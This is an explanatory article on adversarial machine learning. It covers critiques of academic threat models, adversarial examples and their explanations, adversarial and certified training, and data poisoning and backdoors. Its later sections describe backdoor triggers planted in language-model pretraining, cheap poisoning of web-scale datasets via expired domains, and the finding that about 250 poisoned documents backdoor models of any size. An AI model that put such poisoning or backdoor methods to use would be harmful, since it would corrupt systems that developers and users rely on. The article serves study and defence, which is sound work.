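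The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues is the stop sign. Researchers often justified their work by warning that someone might subtly alter a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the same person could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows them down. Similarly, an attacker who has to pass both a face recognition camera and a human guard would do better with a good prosthetic disguise than with patterned glasses that fool only the camera. Gilmer and colleagues exempted some older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, which had based its attackers on real ones.

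In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, describe trying to break deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. They concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than the ones in the literature and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them.

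"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, argues that real attackers use simple tactics instead. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would alter the model's error, and many of the strongest attacks use it to decide what to change. Calculating it exactly requires access to the model's internals.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognize fraudulent web pages. They report that the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples in July 2022, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues put the number of uncertain samples at 4,600 and say that the team identified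 100 adversarial examples, made by relatively simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work against commercial systems, but weaker evidence that attackers use nothing else, because the team examined only pages the detector could not classify confidently. A page that fooled it completely would have passed as legitimate and never reached them. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this at the end of their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

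They make a stronger case about the resources attackers need. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The system combines results from several layers and delays its response, so a spammer may not learn which action led to detection. Lowd and Meek's attacker, who gets a clear answer to every query, would struggle against this system.

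Query counts can also give the wrong idea of the effort and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their expertise in phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labor.

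### What practitioners and recent evidence add

Surveys show that many companies have not treated these attacks as urgent. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and one respondent said of the subject, "This looks futuristic." Of the 25 organizations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only six organizations were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning software was already protected, so their low concern is poor evidence that the danger is small.

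Other surveys suggest that practitioners do meet attacks, mostly crude ones. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites 15 interviews that found evidence of rudimentary real-world attacks. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a survey of 271 practitioners and compares their systems with the threat models of the six most studied attacks. All six attacks applied to some systems in use, but research often assumed that attackers had access to information that is seldom available in practice. This supports a narrower criticism than the one about stop signs, since the attacks are possible but researchers make them look easier than they are.

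Records of actual fraud also suggest that attackers use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face recognition service ID.me in the second half of 2020 by people fraudulently claiming unemployment benefits. These people wore masks, showed pictures or videos of other people, or used deepfakes. In a later case, a man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licenses verified.

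More recent phishing research supports this. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) examined 6,000 cases in which detectors had failed. Some fraudulent pages had simply left out the logo, which defeats a detector that relies on the logo to identify the brand a page is imitating.

Some claims about what attackers do are more confident than the direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, states that there is no concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade one. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and does not report a new search. It does give good reasons to expect the finding to hold in its own field. Outsiders can't normally query an intrusion detector, and the features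 of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each of them freely.

Some recent work asks instead what a defender should pay. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a robust one that resists attacks but is less accurate on normal inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when:

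z = p × A

With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model is therefore worth having only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%, even before counting the computation needed to train it, which can be 100 to 1,000 times greater. If each successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary error, the robust model is worth having as long as its accuracy stays above about 86.3%. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved in error. An honest borrower may return the money, but a criminal may already have moved it abroad.

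The calculation treats p as fixed, which conflicts with the spam game. Attackers choose whether to attack, and are more likely to do so when it is profitable. A company that sees few attacks today might see many more once criminals learn that its model is easy to fool.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to make such judgments. A system's owner answers questions about what a particular attacker could reach and how much damage each kind of failure would do. Software then combines the answers with success rates from published experiments and ranks the attacks. In trials on six systems, the rankings agreed well with expert opinion. However, the success rates come from laboratories, and agreement with experts doesn't show that the rankings correctly predict what attackers will do.

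### What worst-case tests can still measure

Worst-case testing can be defended even if real attackers guess. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. The paper treats this as much the same search as a gradient-based attack, except that the gradient identifies promising changes, while the guesser has to find them by chance. On this view, gradients let a tester quickly find weaknesses that a patient attacker might find slowly.

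That is plausible, but the paper assumes the similarity without testing it. If a thorough gradient-based search finds no way to fool a model, a guesser limited to the same changes will probably fail too. But if the search succeeds, the tester learns only that a weakness exists, not whether a guesser would need a hundred attempts or a hundred million to find it.

The words "limited to the same changes" matter because white-box tests assume the attacker knows a great deal, but many of them tightly restrict what the attacker may do. A model could resist every tiny alteration to the pixels of a web page and still fail when a criminal deletes the logo. Researchers can therefore defend worst-case testing against the complaint that real attackers know less than assumed. That defense doesn't address Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about the rules, because a test that forbids the attacker's easiest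 move is not a worst case.

A system may also be hard to attack even if its model fails a white-box test. Evtimov and colleagues knew every component of the systems they attacked, including the models' parameters, and still found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt. They recommended that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise see value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because companies are most likely to face such attackers. These defenses would fail a white-box test but might still make an attack not worth attempting.

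## Evasion attacks and adversarial examples

Evasion means changing an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong. A spammer who pads a message with innocent words is evading a filter, and so is a criminal who deletes the logo from a fake bank page. Most evasion research, though, concerns the narrower problem of an attacker who may change an image only slightly.

### The bounded adversarial example

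Take an image x that a classifier f correctly labels y. The attacker adds a change δ, a list of small positive and negative amounts, one for each number in the image file. The result is an adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

- f(x + δ) ≠ y
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is a limit that researchers fix in advance. They usually measure size by the largest change to any single pixel value. Researchers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so they write the common limit of 8 steps out of 255 as 8/255. Other measures give different problems; for example, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attackers who may alter only 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels.

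A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which no adversarial example exists within the limit. Nobody can check every possible change, so testers run several strong attacks and count the images that survive. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the resulting figure is only an upper bound, because a better attack might break more images. In the 50-pixel study, for example, two existing attacks failed to break six images, and a new attack broke all six.

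Researchers limit how much an attacker may alter an image because some changes should change the model's answer. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, "dog" is correct. Researchers want only alterations that would leave a person's label for the image unchanged, but they have no formula for that, so they require the altered image to stay within a small distance of the original. Using a fixed distance also lets them compare defenses on equal terms.

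Rando and colleagues call robustness within such a limit a necessary but not sufficient condition. A model that fails on changes too small to see cannot be secure against an attacker who can make larger ones, but passing this test doesn't show that a model can withstand changes outside the limit, some of which are just as hard to notice. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel barely alters how it looks, but it changes pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255.

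Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran a small study in which they showed people adversarially altered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Roughly 10% of the images no longer fitted their original labels. At that resolution, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range is sometimes enough to change what a picture shows, so a model with perfect robust accuracy would have to disagree with people about some of the images.

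### How tiny changes add up

A simple linear classifier shows how invisible changes can have a large effect. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and the classifier multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". To push the total up, an attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 8/255 and darkens every other pixel by the same amount. Each pixel contributes only about 0.0003, but all the contributions point the same way:

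10,000 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 3.1

If the attacker instead brightens or darkens each pixel at random, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so the total moves by roughly:

√10,000 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.03

Random noise therefore has about a hundredth of the effect, although it changes every pixel by just as much, so a model can cope well with grainy photographs and still fail against an attacker.

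*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the general rule. If an image has n pixels, the weights have an average size of m, and each pixel can change by at most ε, the worst-case shift in a linear model's output is ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. With the same weights and ε, the worst-case shift for an image of 100 pixels would be only 0.03.

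Whether a shift of 3.1 changes an image's class depends on the score before the attack. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that small changes to an image are enough to change its class when its score is small compared with the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that sum is 100, so an image with a score of 1 changes class once each pixel moves by slightly more than 0.01, or about 2.6/255. An image with a score of 5 keeps its class even when each pixel moves by 8/255.

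### The founding experiments

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. The detectors counted keywords that describe a file's contents, such as embedded objects. Removing an object might break the file, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords, and the limit on the number added represented the attacker's effort. A linear detector missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The attacker did nearly as well without seeing the detector's parameters, by training a copy on 100 files the detector had labeled.

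Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because the attack had a weakness. It followed the gradient, which was almost zero for many malicious files, so the search stopped without making progress. The attack worked much better after Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew each file toward harmless ones. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments with showing for the first time that nonlinear malware detectors were vulnerable, contrary to an earlier report.

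Later in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used optimization to search for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and found one for every network and image they tried. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labeled a series of barely altered photographs "ostrich". On handwritten digits, changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

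Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that slow search with a one-step attack that needs a single gradient calculation. With the limit ε set at 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, and its average confidence was 97.6%. That limit is large, but people can still read the digits because they are essentially black on white. For a photograph, a change of 0.007 was enough to cause an error, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

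### Competing explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks fail for the same reason as the linear classifier above. Designers build networks largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. The success of the one-step attack supports this explanation, because the attack treats the network as linear. So does *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which describes one fixed change that makes a network mislabel most natural images. In a linear model, the most damaging change is also the same for every image on one side of the boundary. Linearity explains how a model can be so sensitive, but not why training produces such a model when deep networks can also represent functions that resist these attacks.

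Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that the sensitivity is useful. Let a feature g(x) be any number computed from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks, and let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Write E for the average over all images. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y × g(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted change for each image:

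E[min over δ of y × g(x + δ)] > 0

Some features predict an image's label but are easy to erase or forge. A faint texture, for example, might be common in photographs of cats. Ordinary training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label, so the model learns the texture as readily as it learns the shape of the ears.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this theory by slightly altering each training image, say of a dog, so that an ordinary model called it a cat. They then labeled it "cat", so the whole training set looked mislabeled to a person. A new model trained on these images still did well on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. Only the alterations connected the images with their new labels, so the alterations must have contained real information about cats. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) adds visual evidence. Averaging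 the changes that many networks produced for the same image canceled much of the noise and revealed recognizable shapes, including a frog.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that there might be other causes, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues found evidence of one (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026). They made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained the same way from different random starting points. When they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recolored these images, the network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time under the same treatment. The researchers call the fragile kind "bugs", meaning blind spots of a single network. Bugs were common when ε was very small, while stronger attacks relied mainly on features.

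Ilyas and colleagues also reported in 2019 that ordinary training on a dataset they had built to contain only robust features produced a fairly robust model. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the model's robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a model trained directly to resist attacks. They found that fragile features remained in the supposedly robust data.

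A shortage of data is another possible cause. Biggio and colleagues noted that a finite training set leaves the model's output almost unconstrained in regions with few examples. If this were the main problem, more data should help a lot. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that ten times as much data reduced attack success by only about 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by about 13.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that even with unlimited data of perfect quality, current methods would level off near 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

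A fourth line of work concerns geometry. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved for an artificial dataset that if any model has even a small error rate, the average point must lie close to an error. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that real networks confidently assigned to a given class. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary network confidently called cats varied in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of a single class varied in 10 to 20. Many of the network's "cats" looked like pure noise to a person. If the images that a network calls cats fill so much of the space, a picture of a dog will always have one of them nearby.

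Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer such directions, as this account predicts, but this is a correlation, and training for robustness might produce both effects. The feature theory has the most direct experimental support, because the results from the mislabeled training set are hard to explain any other way. But these accounts are largely compatible, and a network could easily have all four problems at once.

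### Transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Because of this property, called transfer, an attacker who can't see the target's parameters may be able to develop examples using a substitute model, as in the PDF experiment. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by making examples for one digit classifier and testing them on others. The table shows the share of examples each classifier got wrong, with random noise for comparison.

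| Examples made for | Linear classifier | Network with 100 units per layer | Network with 200 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Network with 100 units per layer | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% |
| Network with 200 units per layer | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% |
| Nothing (random noise) | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The noise was larger than the adversarial changes but caused far fewer errors, so transfer is real, though uneven. Examples made for the linear classifier hardly affected the networks, while those made for the networks caused the linear classifier to make many errors. Szegedy and colleagues also found transfer between networks trained on entirely separate sets of digits, which is evidence that adversarial examples are not accidents of a particular training set. The feature theory can explain transfer, because two models trained for the same task will probably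 learn many of the same fragile features.

### From image files to physical objects

All of these attackers edit the image file. Someone who wants to fool a camera controls only an object in front of it, and the object's appearance in the image varies with angle, distance, lighting and focus. A change of 0.007 per pixel is unlikely to survive being printed and photographed. Attacks on physical objects therefore tend to use bold patterns over a limited area, like the altered stop signs and patterned glasses mentioned earlier. People can see these patterns but may not find them suspicious.

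A limit such as 8/255 doesn't describe this attacker, who may change some pixels completely and others not at all. A success rate for a physical attack also means little without the test conditions. A sign that fools a classifier in a close, well-lit photograph may not fool it from a moving car, whose camera records the sign in many successive frames. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest some examples would survive better than others, because their "bugs" mostly vanished after small rotations and color changes. But they made those changes in software, which is a much easier test than one on a street.

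### Adversarial training

The most successful defense is to train a model on attacks against itself. Adversarial training minimizes the same total loss as ordinary training, but with each loss taken after the worst permitted change to the image:

max ℓ(f(x₁ + δ₁), y₁) + … + max ℓ(f(xₙ + δₙ), yₙ), where every ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The developer attacks the current model, adjusts its parameters so that it labels the attacked images correctly, and repeats this throughout training. The developer must create new attacks each round because the model keeps changing.

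Goodfellow and colleagues trained the digit network on examples from their one-step attack, which reduced its error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the new network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, and error rates were still 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the test. This is expected from the linear example, since random changes almost never come close to the worst case.

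Developers now usually run a ten-step attack on every training image, so each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, for a task whose original training set has only 50,000. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls.

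Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model will resist attacks. The attack used in training only approximates the worst-case change to an input, and a stronger attack may find harmful changes that it missed. Training against one kind of change also does not necessarily protect a model from other kinds.

### Certified robustness

A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter the model's answer for a given image. For the linear classifier above, the proof is simple. No permitted change can move the score by more than 3.14, so any image with a score above 3.14 or below −3.14 keeps its label.

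Deep networks have no such simple formula. One approach works out, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take if the pixels varied within the limit. If the correct label scores highest throughout the final range, the image is certified. The ranges tend to be too wide because the calculation includes combinations of values that could never occur, and the error grows with each layer. As a result, many safe images are not certified. Another approach, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, a statistical calculation can show, with a small, known chance of error, that small changes to the image would not alter it.

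RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, includes a certified model from 2020 that is provably robust on 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Standard attacks fail on 32.64%. The proof gives a lower bound and the attacks give an upper bound, so the model's true robust accuracy is between 32.24% and 32.64%. Testing alone could not establish such a narrow range for an uncertified model. But this model labels only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly, which would make it useless for most purposes, and its certificates don't cover rotated images, stickers or pixel changes of 9/255 or more.

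### The price in accuracy

The table lists some notable RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. RobustBench tests each model with a standard set of attacks and lowers its score if someone finds a more effective attack.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
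| Certified model, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| Best adversarial training, October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model was still first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June 2026. Robust accuracy rose by nearly 22 points between 2018 and 2020, but by only 8 in the next four years. On CIFAR-100, which has similar tiny photographs but 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench reaches 75.22% accuracy on ordinary images and 42.66% under attack.

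The difference of about one point in ordinary accuracy between the first and last rows understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the ordinary model is smaller and had no synthetic images to learn from. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. Using only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points but hardly changes the CIFAR-10 gap.

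The best ordinary models classify 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the 2024 robust model makes more than twelve times as many errors on unaltered images. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice only when attacks make up more than about 7% of all inputs. This figure comes from a break-even calculation like that of Raff and colleagues, but with the robust model's errors under attack included.

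The feature theory gives a reason to expect some loss of accuracy, since a model that ignores fragile features discards real information, but it doesn't determine how large that loss must be. Larger models and more data have already reduced it, and people recognize these objects easily but are much harder to fool.

### Models that read images and text

CLIP, a widely used model trained to match pictures with captions, learned from far more varied material than a ten-class image set. Salvatore and colleagues tested whether this broader training had removed the weakness to adversarial examples found in ordinary classifiers. CLIP scores how well an image fits a piece of text. A real photograph of a cat typically scores about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. Using gradients, the researchers produced images that scored at least 0.6 for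 a chosen caption, twice the typical score of a real photograph. These images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, about as many as for a caption of meaningless letters. CLIP therefore has the same geometric weakness as ordinary classifiers. The experiment did not measure how often an attack on a finished product would succeed.

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts such as 8/255, as pixels can, so an attacker has to swap whole tokens, and gradients are a poor guide to which swaps will work. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks on language models than automated searches do. Even so, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, from the research group FAR.AI, found that attacks succeeded steadily more often as the attacker used more computation, including against adversarially trained models. Attackers gained more from extra computation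 than defenders did in every model studied, though the trends suggest that larger models might eventually favor the defense. If a model accepts images as well as text, the attacker can adjust pixels again. Images can also contain written instructions, which raises the question of whether prompt injection is a form of evasion.

### Evasion without a small change

Many real evasions fall outside the definition that limits how much an input may change. When spammers moved their text into pictures, they changed almost all of the filter's input, but recipients could still read the advertisement. Malware authors can rewrite as much of a program as they like if it still does its damage. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites an automated tool that got altered malware past commercial antivirus products 48.3% of the time. Another tool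 evaded one research detector 68.64% of the time and a different one only 13.32%. In these cases the attacker has to preserve what the input does, and the size of the change is a poor measure of that.

Games require an even broader definition. A Go program that beats the best human players can lose to an opponent who plays in a strange but legal way. The opponent does not alter a normal position, so there is no original input x and no change for ε to measure. Only the rules of Go limit what the attacker may do.

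The Go program still makes a definite mistake when it judges a losing position to be safe. The opponent leaves training alone and steers the finished model toward inputs it handles badly, which is evasion in the broad sense. The same could be said of any opponent who wins at Go, so a useful test is whether the strategy would also beat an ordinary amateur. If it wouldn't, the opponent is exploiting a flaw in this program rather than simply playing good Go. The shortage-of-data explanation also fits this case well, since the sensible games a program learns from seldom contain such positions.

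## Poisoning attacks and backdoors

Poisoning attacks change the model, either by corrupting its training data or by tampering with the model directly, whereas evasion attacks change only the input. The attacker may want the model to fail everywhere, on a few chosen inputs, or only when a secret signal appears. Developers are much more likely to notice the first kind of failure than the other two.

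### Indiscriminate and targeted poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, makes a model too inaccurate to be useful. They describe an early attack on spam filters in which the attacker sent spam full of words common in legitimate mail, wanting the filter to catch it. After retraining on these messages, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail.

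Suppose a naive Bayes filter learns from 1,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages. The word "meeting" appears in 100 of the legitimate ones and 10 of the spam ones, so its weight is:

ln(0.01 ÷ 0.10) ≈ −2.3

This makes it strong evidence of honest mail. The attacker now sends 100 more spam messages that contain the word, which puts it in 110 of 1,100 spam messages:

ln(0.10 ÷ 0.10) = 0

The word no longer counts in a message's favor. The attacker supplied less than 5% of the training set. Because one message can hold thousands of words, the same 100 messages could neutralize much of the vocabulary of office mail. Every label is correct, so the attacker did not need to control the labeling.

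Developers can usually detect this kind of attack because accuracy drops sharply on ordinary test data. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice, since it changes the model's answer only for a few chosen inputs or a group of similar inputs. An attacker who controls the labels can add mislabeled examples that resemble the target. Researchers have mostly studied clean-label poisoning, which is harder for the attacker because someone else assigns the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware samples that attackers upload to a sharing platform, where antivirus software labels them.

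In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model directly. Most research on this concerns federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a central server. A compromised device can send a malicious update. An attacker might also supply a pretrained model that contains a flaw. A developer who uses that model could inspect all of their own training data and find nothing wrong.

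### Backdoors

A backdoor is planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. Write f for the model that clean training would have produced, g for the backdoored one, and t(x) for an input x with the trigger added. The attacker wants:

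- g(x) = f(x) for ordinary inputs
- g(t(x)) = the attacker's chosen answer

The attacker has to create this link during training and then get the trigger into an input to the deployed model. A patch added to a photograph has no backdoor to activate in a clean model, and poisoning the training data doesn't help an attacker who can never get the patch in front of the camera. Targeted poisoning doesn't need the second step, because the attacker can wait for the chosen input to arrive.

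In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor trigger made of ordinary text that would appear naturally on a particular company's computers. The attacker had to choose the text during training, but didn't need any access to the deployed system because the victim would supply the trigger.

Ordinary tests check only the condition on g(x). If a trigger occurs by chance in one input in a million, a test set of 10,000 examples has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even then, the error would lower measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard capability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean version.

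### Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal

Vassilev and colleagues note that real poisoning attacks are difficult because the attacker needs influence over training, but they list three documented cases. The best known is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and took offline within 24 hours, after users got it to post racist abuse. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so it would let later malicious messages through.

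The third case involved VirusTotal, a service that analyzes suspicious files. Someone submitted many slightly different versions of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, some of these files would not run but were still classified as members of the family. This is good evidence of corrupted data, but it doesn't show how much the files harmed any detector trained on them.

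All three systems kept learning from public input after release, so attackers could watch a working system, prepare material for it and submit it through the same channel as everyone else. They can't do this to a model that its developer trains once and then freezes, though they may still get something into the training data for its successor.

Whether Tay was poisoned in the strict sense depends on how it came to produce the abuse. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad* describes a coordinated campaign that exploited a "repeat after me" feature. Those posts were misuse of a feature rather than poisoning, because a bot learns nothing from repeating an insult on command and its next conversation could be normal.

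Other posts are better evidence of poisoning. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and later generated offensive posts of its own. A case record from the security organization MITRE, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, adds that the campaign skewed Tay's dataset and that Tay then used abusive language with users who had done nothing to provoke it. If so, some users' input changed what Tay produced for others, which is what poisoning requires.

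The technical details remain uncertain. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Tay's website promised "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", but that could describe retraining or just a growing store of phrases. Microsoft's apology did not explain the precise vulnerability, according to Lee's BBC article *Tay*. The most likely explanation is that Tay was partly poisoned and that some of its most notorious posts were just repetition.

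### Why web data widens access

Developers of large models collect training data from the public web, so an attacker may be able to poison even a system that does not learn continuously. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed that hundreds of earlier papers had assumed an attacker could alter the training data, and asked whether this was possible in practice.

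Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the images would take up too much space or raise copyright problems. Each developer downloads the images later, and some of the addresses may have new owners by then. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, which is 40,000 images in a dataset of 400 million. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined. The attacker could replace the images but not the captions.

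Other datasets are periodic copies of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made during those minutes preserves it. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

Developers discard much of the web text they collect, so text planted online may never reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a way to estimate how much planted text would survive this selection. They concluded that public discussion sections are a feasible route. This means many more people could attempt an attack, because they would not need to own a site or edit an encyclopedia.

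### Does a larger model need more poison?

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

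They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. This made 24 combinations, each trained three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behavior was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They compared each model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

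The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The table shows what a small share of the training text those 250 documents made up.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
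| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The number of poisoned documents the attacker needed hardly changed between the smallest model and the largest, although the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text. If the attacker had needed the same percentage of the training data for every model, the number would have risen from 250 documents for the smallest to about 5,400 for the largest.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

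### From gibberish to serious harm

Anthropic calls the gibberish behavior in the study low-stakes and says the team chose it because it is easy to measure in a model that has not been fine-tuned. An attacker could use it to make a model useless on pages that contain the trigger. But producing random text takes no skill, while a backdoor that inserts a subtle flaw into working software would require the model to do something difficult correctly. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behavior or larger models.

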